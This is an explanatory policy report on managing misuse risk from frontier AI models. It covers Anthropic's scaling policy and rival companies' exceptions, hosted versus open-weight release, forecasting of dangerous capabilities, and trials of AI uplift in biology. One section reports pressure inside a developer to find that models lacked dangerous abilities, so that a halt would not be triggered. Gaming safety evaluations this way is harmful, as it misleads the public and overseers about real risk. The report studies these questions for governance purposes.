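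Anthropic's reports should reveal a total like this, because they have to describe absolute risk, but the policy does not say what total would be too high. Outsiders also mostly have to trust the company's own account. Anthropic must get an external review only when a report covers a model that can automate or greatly speed up AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. A model that was good at helping people make weapons but could not speed up AI research this much would not require one.

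Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request a review of any report. Under version 3.0, all staff with ordinary security clearance were to see the full reports, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises only that at least 200 employees will see the full text and that the rest will see a version with minimal cuts.

### The pressure to stay under a threshold

A promise to halt can distort the tests that would trigger it. GovAI explains that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one of its higher thresholds, because doing so would have required very expensive protections or a pause. This could mislead the public about the risk. Karnofsky, who experienced this inside Anthropic, describes an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that protections would be ready, although he does not think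 Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

His account also suggests that some people at Anthropic took the promise seriously. If everyone there had expected the company to ignore the policy, nobody would have worried about declaring a threshold crossed. GovAI, however, had already thought an actual pause unlikely, which was one reason it worried less than others did about losing the promise.

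Any limit with serious consequences creates this pressure. Removing the consequences makes it easier for a company to be honest about the risk, but an honest report of high risk then leads to less action. A company could keep the consequences and let someone else judge whether it has reached the limit, which raises the question of who should enforce limits.

GovAI at first reacted badly to version 3.0 but became more favourable after studying it. It saw three choices for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception for rivals, or drop it and explain why. Using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that each model added little risk, even when that was untrue. GovAI preferred the last choice because it thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise that a company won't keep. It also valued the reports because they cover internal models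 and explain the reasons for decisions.

It still argued that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. It suggested that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval for every model above a certain level of ability. It also argued that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should have been pressing harder for regulation.

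The three choices leave out some compromises. Anthropic could have promised a halt of limited length, or promised to keep an inadequately protected model off the market while continuing to study it. Either promise would have required a much smaller sacrifice than stopping for years, and Anthropic's employees and the public would have known what to expect.

### Exceptions at other companies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also allow exceptions based on what rivals do. OpenAI can use its exception only after a competitor has released a similar model without comparable safeguards, and it must announce that it is doing so. This is narrower than the exception in the second version of Anthropic's policy, which applied even if a rival was only about to pass a threshold. Google DeepMind's exception is looser, since it depends only on whether others adopt similar protocols.

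Meta's baseline has a similar effect because it includes other companies' models. When a rival releases a model that can help with an attack, the same ability in Meta's next model may no longer count as a new danger, and Meta doesn't have to invoke an exception or announce anything.

One careless release could therefore loosen the rules at several companies at once. OpenAI might relax a safeguard, Google might postpone a protocol, and Meta might stop counting an ability that would have restricted its next model. GovAI also worried that companies that had modelled their policies on Anthropic's would weaken their promises without adding anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports. OpenAI's rules require it to stay stricter than the competitor, which somewhat limits how far it can follow a careless one, but two companies that kept responding to each other could still end up with much weaker safeguards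 than either had planned.

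## The case against basing decisions on forecasts of a model's risk

Some critics think developers shouldn't decide whether to halt or release a model based on a risk forecast, because the harm depends mostly on factors outside the model. A speaker in a discussion published by Lawfare questioned the common assumption that the model is "the primary choke point" for preventing catastrophic misuse. These critics would restrict fewer models and put more effort into making attacks harder to carry out.

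### Defences outside the model

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, and Data & Society, a research institute, submitted joint comments on the first NIST draft. They stressed NIST's own point that misuse depends on attackers and on society's defences as well as on the model. Tests of the model don't measure attackers or defences.

The ransomware example shows how much defences can matter. In the last step of the attack, the gang has a 50% chance of locking the files so that the company cannot restore them. Suppose better backups cut that to 25%. Damage without the new model then falls from $50 million a year to $25 million, and damage when every gang can use the model freely falls from $84 million to $42 million. Releasing the model with better backups therefore leads to less damage ($42 million) than withholding it and leaving the backups as they are ($50 million).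 Better backups also reduce the damage from gangs that use rival models, stolen models or no AI.

The lowest figure, $25 million, comes from both improving the backups and withholding the model. A developer can also withhold a model immediately, whereas thousands of other companies would have to buy and test the backups.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the broadest version of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They want many kinds of defence against AI risks and call resilience "the most neglected component today". Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they look for protections that still work when attackers have good models. They accept that slowing AI can provide more time, but criticise those who treat it as the main way to keep society safe.

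They also argue that AI will transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. That should slow the defences too. A hospital that takes years to adopt AI will probably take years to replace its old computers. Criminals face some of the same delays, but a gang of ten people can change its methods faster than a hospital chain can. If defences will arrive late, holding back a dangerous model for a year becomes more useful.

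### More uses than anyone can list

A general-purpose model has too many uses for its developer to foresee. The AI Alliance gave the example of a model that summarises text, which someone could use on a restaurant's lunch options or on the threats from a terrorist organisation, two uses with very different risks. The alliance thought that companies building products on a model were often better placed to reduce these risks, because they know what the product is for.

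People can also make a model more dangerous after its release without retraining it. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP, 2024), including Kapoor and Narayanan, noted that attackers could add software that checks the model's work, or use more computation on each task. This might improve a model's hacking as much as moving to a new generation would. A forecast based on the model alone would then be too low, which is a reason to distrust the forecast but also to leave a wider margin of safety.

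Experts can also overlook simple attacks. CDT and Data & Society warned that a red team of specialists in complex hacking might neglect phishing, and that a team of biologists might not consider how someone could use a model to spread false information during an outbreak.

However, a developer doesn't need a complete list of uses to make the comparison. The AI Alliance itself accepted that developers "can and should identify the most significant ones". If three threat profiles already put a model's estimated risk above the tolerance, the estimate will still be too high after someone thinks of a fourth. Missing uses are a much bigger problem when the estimate is within the tolerance, because including them could push it over.

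### What the commenters asked NIST to change

Commenters on the NIST drafts had different aims. The Software & Information Industry Association, which represents nearly 400 companies, objected mainly to the burden. SIIA (2024) said methods for understanding and reducing misuse risk were in their infancy, and wanted the institute to label practices "aspirational" if they had no technical guidance. It thought any developer would struggle to meet the draft's conditions for release, and that developers of open models might be unable to.

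SIIA also thought people would expect companies to reduce the risk to zero, even though the draft let each company set its own tolerance. It feared that governments would turn the voluntary advice into law, since Colorado had already drawn on NIST guidance in its AI law.

The second worry is reasonable, but a published tolerance would help with the first. A company that states a limit of one in 100,000 per year has publicly accepted some risk. After an attack, it can explain that it never promised zero risk more easily than a company that promised only to manage risk "adequately".

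CDT and Data & Society wanted developers to weigh a model's benefits better. They objected to developers choosing a risk tolerance "in a vacuum", before knowing what the model can do, what safeguards would cost and how much good it might do. They were concerned that developers would read the draft as telling them to withhold any model with a risk they could not remove, even if its benefits clearly outweighed that risk.

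But they did not want to leave the weighing to the companies' discretion. They warned that developers might overestimate the benefits, and asked the institute to recommend that companies document both their risk tolerance and how they reached it. They also wanted companies to consult epidemiologists, social scientists and the groups most likely to be targets. This would add to the work SIIA was complaining about.

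A company that revises its risk tolerance after testing loses the advantage of having set it in advance. Publishing the reasons for each change would at least let outsiders see whether the benefits had grown or the company had only become more eager to release the model.

Omaar (2024), in *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, gave the views of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. It asked for four improvements:

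- separate treatment of predictable risks, such as those in drug development, and risks that depend on context, such as those from chatbots
- attention to systems of several AI agents, in which misuse can spread from one to another
- a way to report misuse after release
- advice tailored to open and closed models

None of these requires a developer to stop forecasting.

The second draft removed the instruction for developers to name an unacceptable level of risk. CDT called the draft "a marked improvement", partly because it had fuller advice on weighing benefits.

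### Help available elsewhere, and benefits lost

Advocates of open models want developers to count only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do. In its *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024), Stanford's institute for human-centred AI asked for a statement that the guidance should not discourage open release "absent evidence of marginal risk". This wording puts the burden of proof on those who would withhold a model. A developer can then release a model that nobody has tested properly, because there is no evidence of marginal risk.

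Evidence about marginal risk also goes out of date. In 2024 the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, found that no model at the time gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than sources on the internet, but warned that future models might. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Opus 5.5 as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons.

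A developer therefore has to estimate marginal risk again for each new model, and before release this estimate is a forecast. Princeton CITP asked developers to find ways to quantify marginal risk and, where it is low, to consider alternatives to delaying or halting a release. Developers would still compare predicted risk with a limit. The main difference from the institute's first draft is that they would give more weight to the baseline.

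Withholding a model also keeps it from defenders. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argued that proposed restrictions on open models "could actually further weaken cybersecurity readiness". The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argued that limiting access concentrates control of AI in a few companies, while government and industry underfund long-term defences.

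Princeton CITP suggested giving early access to people who write critical software, so that they can fix security holes. This would preserve much of the defensive benefit. But early access means delaying access for everyone else, and a developer needs some forecast of misuse to decide which models justify the delay.

### When the developer can withdraw the model

The critics' main alternatives are monitoring after release, incident reporting, controls on physical materials and faster patching. How well the first two work depends on whether the developer hosts the model on its own computers or lets people download the weights.

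| Measure | Hosted model | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can watch for misuse and close accounts | The developer cannot see what people do with their own copies |
| Incident reporting | The developer can strengthen safeguards or withdraw the model | Reports help defenders and improve later models, but existing copies stay the same |
| Controls on materials | Useful if the attack needs materials that are hard to get | Equally useful |
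| Faster patching | Useful, and the developer can let defenders start first | Useful, but attackers get the model as soon as the developer publishes it |

Suppose the ransomware developer releases a hosted model, its safeguards fail completely, and the model adds $34 million of harm a year. If the developer notices and withdraws it after two months, the added harm is about $5.7 million. If the developer had published the weights instead, the harm would continue. Even if better defences halved the added harm every year, the total would approach $68 million, about twelve times the harm from the same mistake with the hosted model.

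In June 2026, the US Commerce Department cut off access to Anthropic's hosted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about cyberattacks. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* describes a worldwide shutdown, while *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) describes a ban on access by foreign nationals. The day after the cutoff, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM 5.2, whose weights anyone can download. According to R Street, it performed within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. The department had no comparable way to withdraw GLM 5.2 from people who had downloaded it.

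R Street, which opposes treating openness as inherently risky, sees the episode as evidence that restrictions on American models help Chinese competitors. But models with similar overall performance can differ in hacking ability. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reported a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Withdrawing a hosted model could therefore give defenders a few months to patch their systems, but it would achieve little if they didn't use the time.

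Monitoring a hosted model works best against harms that happen often. A developer can learn from the first few of a gang's hundreds of frauds and stop the rest, but if someone uses the model once to make a biological weapon, the developer may learn of it only after people fall ill. NIST's workshop presentation *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates formal incident reports to a government body from the continuous exchange of safety information. That exchange could include warning signs that developers notice before an attack.

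Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. CDT asked the institute to encourage methods that show developers only anonymised, aggregated information about what users ask. These methods can reveal that a type of misuse is becoming more common, but a developer would have to examine individual users' activity to find one person planning an attack.

### When the developer publishes the weights

The AI Alliance objected that the first NIST draft expected developers to monitor their models and withdraw access, which is incompatible with open release. The Alliance instead proposed collecting reports of harmful outputs, paying people who find flaws, and fixing the problems. These fixes would protect honest users who install the new version, but criminals would keep the old one.

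The alliance's objection is correct, but it makes the decision before release more important, because a developer that can't correct a mistake afterwards has to rely on what it can predict and test beforehand. The alliance accepted part of this and suggested that developers of open models use red teams and train their models to be safer before publishing them.

A developer can delay publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's second draft suggested offering a model over the internet first to learn about its effects, and publishing the weights later. The developer could then add evidence of actual misuse to its forecast. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also supports releasing open models in tiers, along with investment in safeguards and in society's preparedness. Even so, a few months online with little observed misuse would not prove that a model was safe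 to publish, since its safeguards might have prevented misuse that becomes possible once people can remove them.

Anthropic's chief executive also distinguishes between open models by their capabilities. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) says the company has never advocated banning them and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Anthropic sells access to hosted models, so it would gain from restrictions on free competitors. But anyone who accepts the distinction has to judge a model's capabilities before its weights are public.

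### Harm that nobody can undo

Resilience is least reassuring when a single failure could kill many people, because deaths in a pandemic can't be reversed the way a company can restore its files after a ransomware attack. The online essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* argues that there is "no plan at all for defense" against many of the most serious risks from open models, and criticises the leaders of AI companies for leaving these models out of their forecasts.

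*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) at least proposes a plan for biology, which covers screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks, tracing attackers and preparing to respond. Screening could stop an attacker whichever model had helped, and the prospect of being traced might deter some people. The paper's chapter on prevention includes the risks of general-purpose AI models, so it treats resilience as an addition to controls on models.

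Building these defences also takes forecasting. Governments have to decide which DNA sequences to screen for and how much protective equipment to store, and software companies have to decide which security holes to patch first. Those choices depend partly on what attackers will soon be able to do with AI. A developer's forecast could help with them even if the developer decided to release the model.

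A developer that releases a model without forecasting its risk, or without naming a risk limit, still accepts some risk without stating it. Critics of forecasts can fairly answer that withholding a model also carries an unstated risk, because defenders might have used the model to prevent attacks. A developer that publishes its estimate of misuse should therefore also publish its estimate of the benefits lost by withholding the model.

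## Can dangerous capabilities be predicted before training?

A developer can predict roughly how capable its next model will be in general, at least a few months ahead. Predicting whether the model will have a particular dangerous ability is much harder, and a training gate depends on that forecast. In its second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute called the abilities relevant to misuse "difficult to predict". Researchers have since measured the size of some forecasting errors.

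### From computation to training loss

The most reliable forecasts concern a quantity that would not interest a criminal. In the main part of its training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it does this. The loss falls smoothly as developers use bigger models and more text. The usual formula for this pattern, known as a scaling law, is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

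In the formula L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, L is the loss, N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the amount of text, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The developer trains many small models, finds the values of E, A, B, a and b that best fit the results, and then puts in the size of the planned model. If a were 0.3, for example, doubling the number of parameters would shrink A/N^a by about 19%. The computation needed is roughly proportional to N times D, so a developer that knows how much computation it can use can work out the lowest loss it can reach.

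The small trial runs have to test many combinations of training settings at each model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. They varied settings such as how much the model changes after each batch of text. They could not see a scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations at each size. They got an imprecise one with 64 and an accurate one only with 256.

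Even then, they warn that small errors compound when a developer extrapolates. Their test model was about eight times the size of the largest model used in the fit. A trillion-parameter model would be almost 4,000 times larger than the test model, so a leading developer also needs bigger and more expensive trial runs.

### From loss to abilities

A developer that knows its model's future loss doesn't necessarily know what the model will be able to do. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On some of the others, models got worse as their loss fell, or got better and then worse, and some tasks had no clear trend.

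On a few tasks, models made little progress and then suddenly improved. This is the worst pattern for a training gate, because every trial model may fail at a task that the finished model can do.

The trends also depended on how researchers set up the test. Lourie and colleagues could compare two studies on ten of the tasks, and the trends clearly differed on three. Scores on a common-sense quiz rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. The tasks were all ordinary benchmarks, so the 39% might be higher or lower for hacking or biology.

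Some evidence suggests that prediction is possible. The 2026 paper relies on an earlier finding that models of different sizes have the same abilities if they are trained on the same data to the same loss. A developer could then learn which abilities to expect at a given loss from any model that had reached it on the same data. But a more advanced model will usually have a lower loss than any before it, and companies keep changing their data, so a developer will usually have no comparable earlier model.

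A recent case suggests that loss can also lead to false alarms. Loss on OpenAI's models began to improve faster than its earlier trend, while two indexes of ability stayed on theirs. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested in December that the gap arose because models differ in how much they benefit from writing more text before they finish an answer. If this hypothesis is right, a developer that relied on loss alone would have expected a bigger jump in ability than it got.

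### Trends across existing models

Another approach extrapolates from the scores of existing models without using the loss. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to do this. Two predict a benchmark score directly from either the computation used in training or the release date. The other four first predict a model's general ability, then use it to predict the score. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, which are based on people choosing between two models' answers, and with a single number that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks.

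The methods were tested on 38 models and six benchmarks. Each method was fitted to older models and then used to predict the scores of newer ones. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models of their time.

| Route to the predicted score | Starting from computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo ratings | 19.7 | 9.5 |
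| Through the summary of many benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods started from the model's release date. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date reflects better training techniques as well as greater computation. If so, compute thresholds miss the effect of better techniques, because they depend on computation alone.

A forecast that is off by 8 points is accurate enough to be useful, but some of the forecasts were made only two months ahead. A developer deciding whether to start training may need to forecast nine months ahead or more. The benchmarks also covered general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, while a dangerous ability may involve a single narrow task. A researcher whose earlier work Pimpale and colleagues cite could predict average performance across many tasks but not performance on individual ones.

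They then forecast the scores of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps. For January 2026, they predicted that agents would complete 55% of the hacking challenges in Cybench with simple tools, and 66% with the best available ones. These forecasts fall on either side of 60%, the score at which the developer in Campos and colleagues' invented example needed stronger security.

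They also estimated that the best agents would complete 90% of Cybench in December 2026, with a 95% range from April 2026 to April 2029. A three-year range is too wide for most companies to plan their security around.

### The Epoch index and Claude Fable 5.2

Most benchmarks become too easy within one to three years, so it is hard to follow a trend for long. To address this, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it rose by about 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

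Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Extending the trend from there gives about 168 for 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the new model scored 174. That put it about five months ahead of the trend, and the best score had risen almost twice as much since June as the trend implied.

Bogaart and colleagues stress that this is a single data point. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 a 90% range of 159 to 166, which is about as wide as Fable 5.2's lead over the trend. Progress has also been uneven, with each new record between September 2024 and June 2026 beating the last by between 0.3 and 6 points, so a forecast that gets the average right can still be far off for the next model.

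A new training method can also change the trend. Models without the new reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year. A forecaster in June 2024 who started from the 130 points of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best model, and added 6 points a year would have predicted 142 points for June 2026, which is 20 points too low. To do better, the forecaster would have had to foresee a training method that no company had yet released.

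Some abilities may also improve faster than others. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these focused on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, making it easy to train a model by rewarding correct ones. A program can also check whether a hacking attempt worked, but a laboratory experiment may take weeks. A forecast based on general progress is therefore more likely to be too low for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

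### METR's doubling time

METR measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the time a human expert would take to do tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

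Earlier forecasters would have expected slower progress. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the historical doubling time at about 210 days and the figure for 2025 at about 135 days. A forecaster who started from a one-hour horizon in March 2025 and used the historical figure would have predicted about seven and a half hours for November 2026. They would have predicted a 27-hour horizon for December 2027, more than a year late.

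Measured time horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a measured horizon of ten hours might have a true horizon as short as about four hours or as long as 23.

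Equal proportional increases in task length aren't equally difficult for models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a study of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A model might therefore stay on the trend for a while just because the next increase is easy.

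Some critics think these trends greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data on work inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that Epoch AI gave some of its staff's work to six models, including the two at the top of its index, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

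These results are a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a measure of useful work, but they are less reassuring about hacking. An employer needs work that is nearly always right, while a ransomware gang can tolerate nine failures from a model if the tenth attempt gets into the network. A group trying to make a biological weapon has less room for error, because each failure uses up time and materials.

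### Forecasts by people

Experts can consider things that a trend line leaves out, such as a new training method, but they can also overreact to recent news. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

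METR's figure in November was 27 hours, so the original forecast looks much more accurate than the correction, though METR had changed its tasks by then and the year was not over. The estimate that prompted the correction was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra knew about this uncertainty but thought that examples of models doing much longer projects also supported the correction.

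ryan_greenblatt had earlier seen good arguments for a jump to eight-hour horizons by August 2025. Progress that year was faster than the historical rate, but the jump did not come.

All of these forecasts were about software. Nobody seems to have published a forecast of how a model would do on a test related to biological weapons and then checked it against the result. The same is true of forecasts by expert panels or large groups of forecasters, even though Campos and colleagues would rely on a panel to connect test scores with risk.

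### Comparison with a proxy model

Testing a proxy model can identify a particular attack, while a trend line gives only a score. In November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues described a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked without human help, studying security fixes that had not yet reached users and working out how to attack the flaws they repaired.

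The researchers could not get the same result with Chrome, but thought better prompts or a stronger model might make it possible. A developer planning a stronger model should therefore assume that it will be able to attack Chrome, and include such attacks in its threat profiles. The developer could also warn browser companies to deliver fixes sooner after writing them.

Proxy models are less useful for predicting the size of the improvement. For instance, a developer that had used Opus 5.5 as its proxy for Mythos 5.2 and expected similar results in Anthropic's scientific exercises would have predicted a time saving little more than half as large as the actual one.

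### What people expected before Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the model "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Anthropic does not appear to have published a forecast of those abilities beforehand, so outsiders cannot check how well it predicted them.

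Amodei's account suggests that Anthropic foresaw the danger in general but not in detail. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day be able to produce biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but less clear what form the risks would take or how to test for them. The first danger he considers undeniable was hacking, and he now believes biological risks "may soon follow".

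Forecasts can be wrong about when an ability will appear or about which abilities will appear. Fable 5.2 and METR's time horizons are examples of timing errors, since people expected those results but not so soon. If the ransomware developer expects its model in a year and a rival's research lets the developer build the same model in seven months, its estimate of $34 million of added harm is still correct, but its safeguards may not be ready.

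The estimate can be wrong if the developer mispredicts which abilities the model will have. The developer expected its model to help gangs only with getting into a network. Suppose the model also helps them avoid detection, raising their chance of success at that step from 50% to 80%. The added harm would then be $84 million a year. Even a perfect forecast of the model's score on break-in tests would not have revealed this second ability, and the developer would have had no reason to prepare safeguards for it.

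A developer can allow for errors in timing by preparing its protections early. It is harder to prepare for an ability that nobody has thought of, though the developer can at least test for many more abilities than it expects to find.

### Gains after the main training run

As Princeton CITP pointed out, better tools and more computation can make a finished model more dangerous, so a forecast made before training has to allow for them. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools, and it solved about 33% of the programming problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. With the best publicly known tools, the same model solved 62%. The 29-point gap is more than three times the typical error of the researchers' best forecasting method.

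Better tools help because a model that can run its own code, read the error messages and try again will correct many of its mistakes. Companies also train models after the main run by rewarding them for succeeding at difficult tasks, which can improve them further. The formula for loss does not cover this stage.

The gang can also raise its chance of success just by paying for the computation to run more attempts. If a model finds a way into a network 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 65%.

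The developer controls the further training and can include it in its forecast. It has much less control over the tools, especially if it publishes the weights, because other people may keep inventing better tools for years. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for recent advances in using more computation per answer.

### Tests during training

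A developer can correct its forecast during training by comparing the actual loss with the predicted curve and testing partly trained versions of the model. Each test shortens the period left to predict. Starting from a 27-hour time horizon, a forecast for one year ahead is about 270 hours using METR's latest doubling time and about 90 hours using the historical one. For one month ahead, the two forecasts differ by only about 10%.

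A partly trained model has not yet had the further training that makes models good at using tools, so testers may wrongly conclude that it is harmless. To avoid this, they can give a copy of the model a short version of that training, along with good tools, before they test it.

Outsiders can do some of this testing too. METR (2026) examined an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before release. It concluded that the model was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, so METR had evidence of the jump well before it appeared in Epoch's index. METR was studying the model's ability to do AI research, not its potential for misuse, but a tester could use the same kind of access to look for dangerous capabilities.

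Tests during training only partly make up for a bad forecast, because the weights already exist by the time the developer finds a dangerous ability. The developer can still stop training, improve its security or start work on safeguards, but it is too late to have those protections in place before training begins.

### Scoring the forecasts

Developers could settle much of this disagreement by publishing forecasts of dangerous capabilities before training and letting others score them afterwards. A useful forecast would name the test, the tools, the computation allowed for each task and the range of likely results. For example, a developer might be 90% confident that its next model will complete between 50% and 70% of a set of hacking tasks, with standard tools and $100 of computation per task. Outside testers would then run the test on the finished model.

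One forecast is too few to judge a company's accuracy, but a company that releases six models a year and makes five forecasts for each would have 30 results to check every year. If it gives a 90% range for each forecast, about three of the 30 results should fall outside their ranges. If 12 do, the company is far too confident. The extra forecasting work is useful only if the forecasts are also more accurate than a simple line drawn through the scores of earlier models.

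Scoring these ranges would mostly measure errors in timing and size. To find out how often developers fail to foresee an ability at all, someone would also have to list the dangerous abilities discovered in each model within, say, a year of its release, and count how many were missing from the forecasts.

Companies will not want to publish everything, because details of a biological test could help an attacker and a forecast might reveal a company's plans to its competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

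Similarly, a company could give its forecasts to an outside tester before training, and the tester could later publish only how accurate they were. The results would also help developers choose a margin of safety. The ransomware developer doubled its estimates because it had no record of its own errors, but after two years of scored forecasts it would know whether doubling was enough.

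## Can the chance of misuse be estimated well enough?

A developer that knew exactly what its next model could do would still have to estimate how much harm people would do with it. Trials can measure how much a model helps people with a task. Experts can estimate effects that nobody has measured, and records of past attacks show what criminals have already done. The records are most useful for fraud and hacking, because these happen constantly. Biological attacks have been so rare that developers have to rely on trials and experts instead.

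### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, worked in a real laboratory. Seventy-six of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Nobody taught either group the techniques.

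The tasks used a harmless virus and resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Novices with models were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as those without, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The result is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

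The models seemed to help a little. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the people with models succeeded about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks suggested that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

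Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect, but it is good evidence that they did not make these novices ten times as likely to succeed.

Whether such a result is within a limit can depend on how the limit is worded. This trial could not show whether a developer had kept a promise that its model would not double a novice's chance of success. If the developer had instead allowed a rise of up to 10 percentage points, the model would pass, because a rough calculation from the counts puts the effect between a 10-point fall and a 7-point rise.

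The trial is weak evidence about later models. The mid-2025 models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that newer models built for biology make fewer such errors. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The study provides even less evidence about skilled attackers. A trained biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while many of the novices could not. Both groups in the study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

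In other ways the trial was easier than a real attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did each task separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish. The 6.6% is therefore not the chance that a novice with an internet connection could build a virus.

### Trials that found larger effects

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found a much larger effect when novices worked on biology problems at a computer. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

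The bottom of that interval, 2.63, is just above the top of Hong and colleagues' interval, 2.62. Both results can be right because they measure different things. A novice can learn from a model what to do next without gaining the skill to do it. An attacker who needs both will gain less than the computer tests suggest.

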